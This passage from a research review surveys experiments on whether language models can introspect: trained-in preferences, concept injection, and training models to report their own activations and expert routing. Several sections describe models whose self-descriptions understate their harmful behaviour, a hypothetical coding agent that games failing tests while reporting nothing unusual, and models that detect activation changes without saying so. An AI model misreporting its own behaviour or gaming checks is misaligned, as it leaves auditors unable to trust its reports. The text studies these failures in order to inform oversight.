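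| Reading | Self-description after the habit is gone | Description of another agent |
|---|---|---|
| Live readout | Changes with the habit | Unaffected |
| Stored self-knowledge | Can stay the same | Unaffected |
| General shift | Changes if the shift is gone | Also leans towards small changes |

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, explain why the fresh-context design cannot show whether a model is reading its current state or recalling stored self-knowledge. They call it "causal bypassing" when the same training examples install both a preference and a separate description of it. A stored description could still be useful, but they expect it to fail more often in unfamiliar situations, since training cannot store a description for each one. Training a model specifically to report its activations can also produce such a bypass, according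 to *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026).

Blandfort and Pawar found what looks like stored self-knowledge when they fine-tuned a model on records of its own behaviour. The training also changed the model's behaviour, so its self-reports partly described how it had behaved before.

There is good evidence for a general shift in the simpler cases. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on risky or safe choices using an adapter in a single layer. The adapter added nearly the same direction to the activations for every token they checked, whether the text was a training question or a description of the Battle of Trafalgar. The direction for safe choices corresponded to words such as "cautious" and "lowering", as well as the seemingly unrelated "clarinet". The researchers also trained a steering vector in place of the adapter. This was a fixed list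 of numbers that they added to the activations just before the model answered, and with it the model described its attitude to risk correctly.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extended this to models that write insecure code and models that play Make Me Say. The table shows the share of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour.

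| What the researchers added | Risky choices | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large adapters in every layer | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| The smallest possible adapter in one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| One steering vector, trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The vectors for risky choices and insecure code pointed in largely unrelated directions, and using one in place of the other rarely produced a correct description. Fine-tuning therefore did not seem to give the model a general ability to describe itself. But the original model might already have such an ability and apply it to whichever vector the researchers add.

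If a single vector changes both the model's choices and its self-description, the self-description is grounded in a weak sense, because removing the vector would change both. But the self-description need not come from introspection, just as the model's description of Lucy as risk-seeking did not come from observing her. The extra training that stopped the model from calling Lucy risk-seeking does not rule out a constant vector, because later layers can respond to the same vector differently in different contexts. Wang and colleagues found that one vector could make a model take risks only when a trigger was present.

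One push towards a familiar concept cannot explain reports of 500 unrelated weights. They would require something specific to each character, perhaps a different vector that becomes active at the name "Macbeth". The overlap Atkinson and colleagues measured makes it less likely that accurate reports come from a description stored entirely separately from what drives the choices. But the model could look up the same stored fact, such as that Macbeth dislikes noise, both when choosing and when reporting. Changing that fact would change the report, so the report would be grounded, although the model would not have observed itself making a decision.

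### From planted preferences to goals that arise in training

Researchers plant a preference by training a model on hundreds or thousands of examples that all follow one rule, and they usually ask the model about it soon afterwards. A goal that arises in ordinary training develops alongside many others, may apply only in some situations, and may conflict with what the developer has taught the model to say about itself. Models that become broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning are an intermediate case. Their training examples contain, for instance, wrong trivia answers or bad advice, but not most of the harmful behaviour that follows.

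*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, by Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, followed three sizes of GPT-4.1 through harmful fine-tuning and then retraining on correct examples. Across 15 versions, how harmful a model was correlated with how harmful it said it was, with a rank correlation of 0.79. But retraining improved the self-descriptions more reliably than the behaviour. Among the models trained on wrong trivia answers, the full-size one nearly returned to normal, while the two smaller ones described themselves as less harmful after retraining but remained considerably more harmful than before the harmful fine-tuning. An auditor who relied on those descriptions would have overestimated how well the retraining worked.

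*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports a sharper mismatch between self-description and behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful material and asked each model whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system. Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned system in 96 to 100 per cent of trials. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the aligned one, yet the worst of their ten answers to each test question was harmful for 65 to 97 per cent of the questions.

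Even the accurate self-descriptions may not involve access to internal states. Weckauff and colleagues point out that a model playing a malicious character can call itself malicious because such a character would. In a preliminary analysis, they also found that harmful behaviour and self-assessment correspond to nearly perpendicular directions in the activations, so training could change one without the other. The wording of the question probably matters too. Bozoukov and colleagues' insecure-code models usually said they wrote insecure code, but asking about that is much closer to their training than asking whether they are aligned.

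For habits from ordinary training, the accuracy of models' reports depends heavily on what they are asked about. Plunkett and colleagues tested two models on consumer preferences that the researchers had not trained into them. Before any training on reports, the models' descriptions correlated with their actual preferences at 0.40 and 0.46. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, the correlation between models' descriptions of their conduct and their actual conduct averaged only 0.04. Common sense helps in predicting the choice of a refrigerator, and no answer reflects badly on the model. Llama 3.3 70B, however, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure, whatever the topic. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models which of two situations would lead to more of a behaviour, the average correlation rose to 0.22, perhaps because the models no longer had to state how often they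 would misbehave. But general knowledge of AI assistants could also explain this improvement.

An experiment closer to ordinary training would train a random preference into the model early, continue with the usual training in how a helpful assistant behaves and describes itself, and then ask the model about the preference.

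## Can a model report internal states that never reach the text?

When researchers train a preference into a model, the model may later report it from the preference itself or from a description of it learned in the same training. Concept injection avoids this ambiguity because researchers add the activation pattern for a concept while the model is running, without changing its weights or the text.

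### How concept injection works

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* applies the test to nine Claude models. Lindsey first needs a pattern for a concept such as bread, and gets it by subtraction:

*v*(bread) = *h*("Tell me about bread") − average of *h*("Tell me about *w*") over 100 other words *w*

Here *h* is the activations in one layer at the last token before the model's reply. The subtraction removes what all such requests have in common and leaves a direction that represents bread, though it may also represent other things.

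Lindsey then tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. The model has to say whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. From just before this question until the end of the reply, Lindsey changes the activations in one layer at every token:

*h* → *h* + *αv*

The number *α* sets the strength. If it is too low, the model detects nothing, and if it is too high, the reply becomes incoherent. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best, in a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

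A model with a strong "bread" pattern in its activations will soon start writing about bread, and it could then infer the pattern from its own reply. Lindsey therefore counts a reply as a success only if the model claims to detect something before or while naming the concept. When the model begins "I notice what appears to be an injected thought", it has written nothing from which to infer the injection, so the influence must have run inside the model, as the internality criterion requires.

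At the best setting, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials. They raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent. At a 3 per cent rate, a "yes" would multiply the odds of an injection by 0.20/0.03, or nearly 7. If one conversation in a hundred contained an injection, a "yes" would raise the probability of an injection to only about 6 per cent. A "no" would hardly change the odds, because the models miss most injections.

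To check whether the injected patterns simply make a model say yes, Lindsey asked unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The patterns did not increase the number of affirmative answers. Opus 4.1 also still succeeded on 18 per cent of trials when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, which suggests that it was not claiming detections just to mention an injected concept such as bread. Explaining the experiment to the model helped a great deal. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept.

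### Detecting a change and naming it

Much larger tests on open models suggest that noticing an injection and knowing its content are different abilities. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4 to 54 per cent of its coherent replies and named the right concept in 1 to 14 per cent. Llama's ranges were 4 to 32 per cent and 1 to 13 per cent. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

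When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75 per cent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21 per cent. Qwen's other wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something happened and then guess what it was, much as Nisbett and Wilson's participants filled in reasons from common sense. A model may still name the right concept, because the injected pattern makes it more likely to write that word.

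The wrong guesses are weaker evidence for this than they look. The automatic grader was told to accept anything in the same "semantic neighborhood" as correct, so "weather" would count for "lightning". Near misses were therefore rarely marked wrong, and the remaining wrong answers were bound to look unrelated to the injected concept. The number of "apple" guesses is still striking, because a model with good access to the content would seldom need a default guess.

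Three further experiments depend less on how the grader treats near misses. In one, the researchers put the concept word into the conversation by replacing the model's earlier "Ok." with, for example, "Bread." Qwen then named the concept correctly up to 18 percentage points more often and detected the injection up to 11 points more often. In another, they stopped adding the pattern when the model began to reply. Detection changed little, but the model mentioned the concept much less often after injections in the middle and later layers. In the third, wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into a reply, while correct ones took about 15 to 43 words on average, perhaps because the pattern takes time to override the default. All three results fit a model that detects the change first and identifies the content later.

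Lederman and Mahowald also tested whether the models were reporting on themselves. They injected a concept as before, but showed the model a transcript of a different AI system and asked whether that system had received an injection. The model had no evidence about the other system, yet for injections in many layers it said yes as often as it did about itself. For those layers, the yes answers seem to reflect a bias towards saying yes to this kind of question. For injections in some earlier layers, the model said yes much more often about itself, which the researchers initially took as evidence that it had direct access to its own state.

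They later withdrew that interpretation because the question about the other system had a much longer prompt. When they asked the model about itself in an equally long prompt, its detection rate also fell. A short prompt about another system raised the rate of "yes" answers, though it often stayed below the rate for the model itself. Some difference between self and other may therefore remain, but it depends heavily on the wording. When the researchers injected a pattern into Qwen's activations at one setting, it also said in 29 per cent of coherent replies that it could feel its hands, and agreed in 16 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect an injected thought more often than it made either of these claims, so a bias towards answering "yes" does not explain every detection, but it probably inflates the rates.

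### An injection that is over before the question

In these experiments the researchers were still altering the activations when the model began its answer, or had only just stopped. But a developer who asks the coding agent about an edit wants to know about a state from earlier in the conversation. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues came closer to that situation in *Latent Introspection* (2026). They added a pattern to the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, whose text they had fixed in advance. They then removed the pattern but kept the cached keys and values, which were the only way it could still affect the model's answer. Finally, they asked the model whether it had detected an injection.

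They measured the probability that the model gave to "yes" as its next word. With a plain prompt, the average was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one, so anyone who sampled answers would have found nothing. They then added a document that explained how later tokens can draw on earlier activations and included the summary of Lindsey's study. With this document, the average was 0.8 per cent without an injection and 39.9 per cent with one. These are average probabilities, not shares of trials, but they show that a state that did not appear in the text had a large effect.

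The model was about as accurate when the researchers falsely said that they had fine-tuned its weights, so the effect did not depend on it understanding what they had done. It was most accurate when they asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and added meaningless filler text. With that prompt, the average of its true-positive and true-negative rates was 84 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. In Llama 3.3 70B, the informative document had the opposite effect and lowered accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent.

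Injection hardly affected the model's answers to factual questions with clear answers, but it raised the probability of "yes" by up to 26 percentage points on questions that already confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Part of the 39-point rise in reported injections may therefore come from a general increase in uncertainty.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a list of nine. They summarised the results as mutual information, the number of bits that the model's choice *Y* reveals about the true concept *X*:

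I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The best prompt gave 1.66 bits of information about which of nine equally likely concepts had been injected, where perfect identification would give 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) and guessing would give 0. With that prompt, the researchers could recover "programming" almost every time and "death" 89 per cent of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". They read these choices from a late layer because the signal weakened before the final output. This partial success seems to conflict with the finding that models only guess the content, but Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injected pattern can persist and affect a later choice without the model recognising it as an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this, and their own results support the distinction, since the prompt that was best for identifying concepts was no better than chance for detecting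 injections.

### Why the default answer is no

The signal weakens in late layers, which suggests that models carry information about injections that their answers leave out. Researchers can see this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion from activations to word scores at an earlier layer. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100 per cent before dropping sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found the same pattern in larger models. When those models denied an injection that had occurred, the ratio of "yes" to "no" probability in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than it was without an injection.

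A possible mechanism comes from Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, who studied Gemma 3 27B. They used transcoders, simplified copies of parts of a model that break its computation into features, each of which responds to something fairly specific. They describe a circuit with two stages:

1. In the layers just after the injection, many "evidence carrier" features become more active. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, and others respond to interjections and informal transitions.
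2. The evidence carriers suppress a smaller set of "gate" features in later layers. The gates favour the answer "no", so the model can say "yes" once they are quiet.

Without an injection, the gates are active and the model denies detecting anything. When the researchers injected concepts but reset the gates to their normal levels, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the gates' suppressed values into runs without an injection, the model reported an injection in up to 25 per cent of trials. Resetting the gates had less effect on the model's ability to name injected concepts. When the researchers started its reply with a claim to have detected a thought, its success rate in naming the concept fell from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent.

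The circuit would explain how a model can detect an injected concept without being able to identify it. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these all act on largely the same gates, so most of the information about which concept was injected is lost by the time the signal reaches them. The circuit also makes it less likely that injection simply pushes the model towards answering "yes". If detection depended on a single direction, the model might detect the difference between two concepts when it was added or when it was subtracted, but never in both cases. Among pairs of easily detected concepts, it did so in both cases 23 per cent of the time.

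The ability seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before this training, Gemma reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. In the open model OLMo 3.1 32B, whose training stages are all public, accurate detection first appeared after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies. Training on the better replies alone did not produce it. No single subject in the preference data was essential, so the models apparently did not learn the skill from examples about introspection.

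Assistant training may also teach models to deny having internal states. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, its detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. The altered model was still about nine times as likely to report an injection when there was one as when there wasn't. An ordinary model's denial is therefore poor evidence that its activations contain nothing unusual.

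### An altered state or just an odd one?

A model can pass all these tests without representing that someone changed its activations. Singh and colleagues point out that in Lindsey's design the statements "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. They therefore added "gaslight" trials, in which they left the activations alone and used the prompt to make the state unusual. The text before the question tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and wants to relate everything to it.

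| Trial | Answer from a detector of unusual states | Answer from a detector of altered activations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, nothing added | No | No |
| Ordinary prompt, concept injected | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt that causes an obsession, nothing added | Yes | No |

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B passed the original test, detecting a fair number of injections with few false alarms, but both also often reported an injection on gaslight trials. Taken at face value, Llama's results on the original test would make it considerably more introspective than the Claude models Lindsey tested.

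That mistake is understandable, because the models could answer only that someone had injected a thought or that nothing had happened, and a prompt about an obsession does put a thought into the conversation. Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a separate answer for manipulation through the text. Llama still performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's results in the first version of the test but also failed the second. A general sensitivity to irregularity would explain all of these results. The models would need to detect only that their activations differ from what the context normally produces, which both an injected pattern and an extreme instruction can cause.

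The failure doesn't prove that the models have no access to their states. Someone can know that they feel dizzy without knowing whether the cause is a virus or a missed meal, and Singh and colleagues agree that a real monitor could likewise detect a state without identifying its cause. Some of the models also seem to have favoured one answer regardless of the trial, which makes their errors harder to interpret.

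Other results limit how general the sensitivity can be. When Lederman and Mahowald made a conversation odd only by replacing "Ok." with "Bread.", their models never reported an injection. Lindsey also found that Claude models could keep an injected concept apart from the text. When he added a "bread" pattern over an unrelated sentence, they could often repeat the sentence when asked to, and name bread when asked what word came to mind. But each question specified which of the two to report, so the model did not have to work out where the word had come from.

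### What the location of an injection adds

If a model could identify where an injection took place, a general push towards "yes" could not explain its answer. In September 2026, Zou, Sun and colleagues tested whether a model could do this in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They listed ten labelled tokens and added a concept pattern at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with the label of the altered token or with "none", and they read its answer from the scores for the first word. As a control, they injected random patterns of the same size. The table shows results with the labels 0 to 9 in order.

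| Model | Right position, concept pattern | Right position, random pattern | Any position, random pattern | Any position, nothing added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 48.3% | 0.8% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6% | 6.7% | 24.9% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2% | 0.0% | 4.6% | 6.7% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 per cent of the time. The models located many concept patterns, but they reported a position no more often with a random pattern than with no pattern. Zou and colleagues argue that a generic anomaly detector would have responded to any change of that size. They also argue that anomaly detection and introspection are not mutually exclusive, because under Lindsey's criteria detecting an internal change can be introspective if the report depends on that change in the right way.

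The random control is less decisive than it seems. The researchers chose the layer and strength that worked best for concepts, screened the models' English vocabulary, and kept the 300 concepts that each model located most accurately. They did not screen the random patterns, so they compared the best concepts with average noise. The added patterns were also three to six times as large as the original activations. Finally, an anomaly detector could be selective without identifying the change as an intervention, if evidence carriers like those in Gemma 3 27B respond only to directions that the model uses for meaningful content.

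In the circuit that Zou and colleagues found, different parts again affect whether the model reports an injection and where it locates it. A set of 32 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, affects whether the model reports any position. One or two heads in a later layer, called router heads, help to select the position. In one experiment, the researchers combined the first set's output from an injection at one token with the router heads' output from an injection at a second token. The models named the second token's position in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the first token's in 3 to 5 per cent. When the first set had its normal output, the models often answered "none" even though the router heads still carried information about the position. The report was therefore not a direct translation of the injected pattern into a label.

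Macar and colleagues found that no single attention head mattered much for detection. The two results are probably compatible, because attention has to move a pattern forward if it is at one earlier token, but not if it is already present at the token where the answer begins.

These experiments answer part of the objection. The models' reports contain information about a particular internal change and are not just a reaction to the question. However, no trial had a token that was unusual because of the text. Zou and colleagues did replace one of the ten tokens with a concept word or a random word, and the models seldom picked it out, but another ordinary word hardly stands out in a list of arbitrary tokens. The critical test would combine the two designs, with a strong textual irregularity at one position and an injection at another.

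### Labels that researchers compute from activations

Injection creates an artificial state. Other experiments ask models to report a state they already have, which researchers define by a calculation on the activations. In the version by Ji-An and colleagues that Singh and colleagues re-examined, the model reads sentences about everyday conduct, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. The researchers choose a direction *w* in the activations *h* and sort the sentences into two groups by their scores:

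score = *h* · *w*

Ji-An and colleagues then show the model a series of sentences with their group labels and ask it to label new ones. Since the labels come from the model's own activations, the researchers took success as a sign that the model can monitor those activations.

However, the labels may also be predictable from what the sentences mean. If *w* separates moral from immoral conduct, all the kind sentences have one label and all the cruel ones the other. The model could then classify the sentences by meaning, as a reader with the same examples could. To test this, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before using them to find *w*. The new direction still gave every sentence a definite score, but the scores no longer matched an obvious difference in meaning. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label.

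Ji-An and colleagues had also used directions chosen without moral labels, those along which the activations vary most. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers for these directions on the model's representations of the individual input words, before any layer had combined them. The classifiers matched or beat the model's own predictions, so an observer baseline built only from the input was at least as good as the model's self-report.

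The same problem affects a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who gave models false statements that contradicted a fact they had learned, such as that the capital of France is Rome. They measured how strongly each answer registered in the model's layers, sorted the results into three groups and asked the model to predict the group. Llama 3 70B predicted correctly 46 per cent of the time for the true answer and 54 per cent for the false one. Classifiers given only the words, such as "France" and "Rome", with no sign that they conflicted, were correct 50 and 55 per cent of the time. Singh and colleagues suspect that the groupings partly reflect how common the names are.

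These controls show that the original results do not require access to internal states. The models may still have that access, since an arbitrary direction may be too hard to learn from a few dozen examples. Aoki and colleagues' experiment with one fixed sentence avoided such clues, but it tested whether models can control their internal states, not whether they can report them.

### From a foreign pattern to the model's own goals

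Injection experiments give the best evidence that a model's statement about itself can depend on activations that are not visible in the transcript. The cached version of the experiment matters most for questions about past behaviour. If an activation pattern in the first exchange can change an answer in the second, a judgement the coding agent made while editing the test could also affect its later explanation.

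Detecting a foreign pattern is a different task from reporting a goal, though. The detection mechanism probably compares the current activations with those the context would normally produce, and a goal trained into the weights helps determine what is normal. If the company had trained the coding agent to get test suites to pass by any means, its activations on seeing a failing test would be the usual ones for that agent, so an anomaly detector would find nothing. The agent could truthfully report that it noticed nothing unusual while pursuing the goal the developer was worried about.

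The reported content is also much simpler than a goal. "Bread" is one concept, whereas an explanation of the edit has to connect an aim, a belief about the expected value and a choice between two files. Lindsey leaves open whether models could report injected propositions, preferences or behavioural tendencies. Lederman and Mahowald limit their conclusion to injections and suggest that self-knowledge of preferences may rely on other mechanisms. The preference studies in the previous section fit that suggestion, because the models often described trained-in preferences they had no reason to find unusual.

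Where the two kinds of report share a mechanism, the injection results give an auditor reason to be cautious about the details. A model might correctly detect that something is influencing it but give a stock explanation of what it is, as Qwen did when it named apples. An auditor who alters a model's activations during a test should also consider that the model may detect the change without reporting it.

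All the models in these studies came out before mid-2026, and the newest Claude model among them is Opus 4.1. The two most capable Claude models did best in Lindsey's experiments, but among the others, detection was not strongly correlated with capability, and versions of the same model with different assistant training gave very different results. The rates may therefore not hold for newer models.

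## Can models be trained to introspect?

The models in the injection experiments had no special training in reporting their activations, and they missed many of the patterns that researchers added. A developer could try to teach the skill by rewarding reports that match a known internal state. But the reward depends only on whether a report is correct, so a model might learn to guess the state from the text instead of reading it.

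Suppose a company picks one neuron in the coding agent (a single number among its activations) that is usually high when the agent reads about prices, and trains the agent to report the neuron's value. The agent could reduce its training error either by learning to carry that number through to its answer or by learning that text about prices calls for a high number.

### Correct for the wrong reason

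Zilu Tang and colleagues show in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* how easily models learn to guess. They trained hundreds of models, typically to report a single value, such as the activation of one neuron at one position in a text. On new text, the reports correlated strongly with the real values. The researchers then overwrote the value while the model was running, which should have changed the report if the model was reading that value. For neurons in early layers, at positions close to the question, the reports often followed the new value, with correlations as high as 0.86. For late layers and earlier positions, the reports matched the new value no better than chance.

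The architecture helps explain where reading fails. Attention has to carry a value from its own token to the answer, and it can do so only in layers above the one that computed the value. A value computed near the top of the stack has few such layers left.

Tang and colleagues then overwrote values during training too, and rewarded models for reporting the overwritten ones:

loss = *w* × (error on natural values) + (1 − *w*) × (error on overwritten values) + *β* × (drift from the original model)

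The model cannot infer a randomly chosen number from the text, so guessing cannot reduce the second term. After this training, reports followed overwritten values in many more places, and reports of natural values also improved slightly. The advantage over ordinary training was larger on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali web pages. But models did not learn to report on neurons or layers that were missing from their training.

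Outdated labels reduce the reward for accurate introspection, which can make guessing the better strategy. Researchers often record the right answers once, before training starts, but training changes the model's weights and therefore its states. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the current state still matches the old label, and *g* the accuracy of the best guess from the text. A model that reads its current state perfectly scores *a*, so guessing earns more reward whenever *g* is greater than *a*. For example, if training has changed 40 per cent of the states, a model that reads them perfectly scores 60 per cent, less than one that guesses with 65 per cent accuracy. Li lists this problem among the main obstacles to training introspection at scale.

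### Models that explain their own features

Freezing the model under study keeps the labels valid. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) left a target model unchanged and trained copies of it, as well as other models, to explain it. In the first task, the explainer received a direction in the target's activations as if it were a word, and described the kind of text that activates that direction, such as "city names". The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B as the target. The first score measures how well descriptions matched reference labels for features left out of training. The second measures how well descriptions of complete activations predicted where similar activity would occur in a text. Both are out of 100.

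| Explainer | Features | Complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (copy of the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with a pre-trained translation step | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The copy also needed less data than Qwen. With 0.8 per cent of the training features, it reached 71 per cent of its final score on the first measure, while Qwen reached 35 per cent of its own, lower final score.

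In two other tasks, explainers predicted how the target's output would change if researchers replaced one of its activations or removed a hint from the prompt. Qwen predicted its own changes exactly in 64.0 per cent of cases on the first task and 83.4 per cent on the second, while Llama predicted Qwen's in 54.1 and 58.1 per cent. Llama was also better than Qwen at predicting Llama, so a difference in the models' overall strength does not fully explain the results.

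Li and colleagues call this privileged access, but a shared format could explain much of it. Llama 3 8B, whose activations are very similar to the target's, explained the target as well as the copy did. The 70B model improved greatly once the researchers taught it to translate the target's activations into its own format. With Gemma 2 9B as the target, its instruction-tuned version beat the copy by 57 to 43 per cent. These results fit Singh and colleagues' argument that an outside model mainly has to learn to translate the target's activations. Li herself sees the shared format as a reason self-explanation should require few resources, which is a practical benefit whether or not it counts as introspection.

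In the activation-replacement task, when the researchers left the activation out of the explainer's input, Qwen's accuracy about itself fell only from 64.0 to 59.9 per cent, still above Llama's accuracy with the activation. Qwen could apparently work out most outcomes without the activation, from the text and its own knowledge of the facts.

### Explanations that keep up with a changing model

If old labels favour guessing, a model trained on them should keep describing its earlier behaviour, but Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that it often does not. They gave Qwen3 8B multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer and trained it to say how its answer would change without the suggestion. The labels came from the model before training and stayed fixed. A penalty kept the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones, but they still drifted somewhat.

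The researchers then looked at new questions where explanations of the old model's behaviour would differ from explanations of the current model's. Qwen's explanations matched its current behaviour in 79 per cent of these cases. The figure was 82 per cent for moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63 per cent for decisions to refuse a request. Another copy of the original Qwen, trained to explain the changed model, did so less accurately than the changed model itself.

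A model could even explain behaviour that it had learned without explanations. Guo and colleagues taught a model arbitrary answers to nonsense science questions while training it to explain its answers to ordinary ones. In 90.5 per cent of cases, it then correctly explained how a hint affected its answers to the nonsense questions. A model that had not learned those answers could predict them only at chance.

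Self-simulation would account for these findings. A question about the effect of a hint contains the original question, so the model can work out what it would answer without the hint. The old labels reward this method as long as the model still mostly behaves as before (a high *a*) and the answers are hard to guess otherwise (a low *g*). When the model's behaviour later changes, the simulation changes with it. An experiment in which the researchers copied activations between prompts also supports this account. The effects on the model's answers and on its explanations correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty and 0.20 before training.

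The effect appeared only under some training conditions. Without the penalty, the model's behaviour drifted much further, and its explanations fitted the old model better than the current one. In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of labels that matched the model's current behaviour. Explanations tracked that behaviour when at least 70 per cent of labels matched, but their accuracy fell sharply at 60 per cent or below. The effect was also absent when training adjusted only a small set of added weights and when it used the lowest learning rate.

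Two results do not fit the idea that a model's advantage in explaining itself is determined by how well its behaviour agrees with the labels. At high learning rates the model drifted further from its old behaviour, yet its advantage in explaining its current behaviour grew. When every label came from Llama, Qwen still explained itself better than it explained Llama, although the two models' correct explanations agreed in only 53 per cent of cases. Its accuracy about itself did fall, though, from 88 to 69 per cent. Labels from another model may do less harm than the random errors in the 70 per cent experiment, because they still describe how a language model might plausibly respond to a hint.

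### Which expert handled this word?

Many current models divide parts of their layers into small subnetworks called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts in a layer and selects the few with the highest scores. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Jonas Geiping trained models to answer questions such as which expert the router in layer 17 scored highest for the word "cat".

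These questions make an unusually clean test. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 256 experts in each such layer, so a random guess is right less than 0.4 per cent of the time. The conversation does not show which expert handled a word, and a model has no stock phrases about it to repeat. No answer is more flattering than another, and anyone with access to the model's computations can check whether an answer is right. Geiping compares this kind of self-knowledge to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are.

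Geiping read each label from the same computation that produced the training error, to avoid outdated labels. The training gave less weight to questions that a simple lookup table could answer. The same word often goes to the same expert, so random guessing is too weak a baseline and a lookup table is needed. The next table shows results for LFM2.5-8B-A1B, which has 32 experts per layer. Its last column covers only questions that the lookup table got wrong.

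| What the model reports | Chance | Lookup table | Trained model | Trained model where lookup fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked expert | 3.1% | 19.0% | 62.8% | 44.7% |
| Expert at a given lower rank | 3.1% | 8.6% | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| Top expert's share of the routing weight | 1.0% | 5.6% | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| Likeliest next token other than the actual one | below 0.01% | 14.1% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
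| Probability it gave to the actual next token | 1.0% | 26.3% | 36.1% | 25.2% |
| Uncertainty of its prediction, in bits | 5.6% | 21.8% | 53.8% | 52.3% |

A version trained only to name the highest-ranked expert was right 70.5 per cent of the time overall, and 62.5 per cent of the time in cases where the lookup table failed. The models with 256 experts per layer also learned to report their routing with some accuracy. Where training had changed the correct answer, the reports mostly gave the new one.

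The lookup table ignores the surrounding text, so a different model trained on the same labels would be a stronger observer. Two further tests suggest that the models may not be reading the router's actual choice. When two experts have almost equal scores, rounding differences can change which one wins even though the text is the same. The trained models usually named one of the two, but could only guess which had won. Geiping also forced some tokens to other experts. Reports stayed above chance for several kinds of forced change, but not when a random expert replaced the top one. One explanation is that a model recomputes which expert its router would normally choose, much as it might simulate an answer.

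The training had mostly small effects on other behaviour. The models less often claimed human attributes, such as being able to scratch a user's head, and may have become slightly more aware of oversight. Their honesty scores stayed broadly the same. Geiping reports that the training preserved capabilities, but accuracy on one set of trivia questions fell from 68.5 to 39.0 per cent in a version trained to report what its middle layers would predict.

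### Explaining behaviour in real conversations

Routing is easy to check, but users don't ask coding agents which expert handled a particular word. *Would this change your answer?* looks for causes that people might ask about. A model answers thousands of prompts from real users, and an agent based on Claude Opus picks out surprising behaviour, then edits the prompts and reruns the model until it finds the cause. In one case, Gemma kept misreading the range of a simple function with parameters named "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" almost eliminated the error.

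The researchers used these investigations to train models either to predict whether a particular edit would change their behaviour or to write an open-ended explanation of the cause. Training on predictions improved every model in every setting, including on questions about planted hints, which were not in the training data. The models became roughly as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 was when it read the same transcripts.

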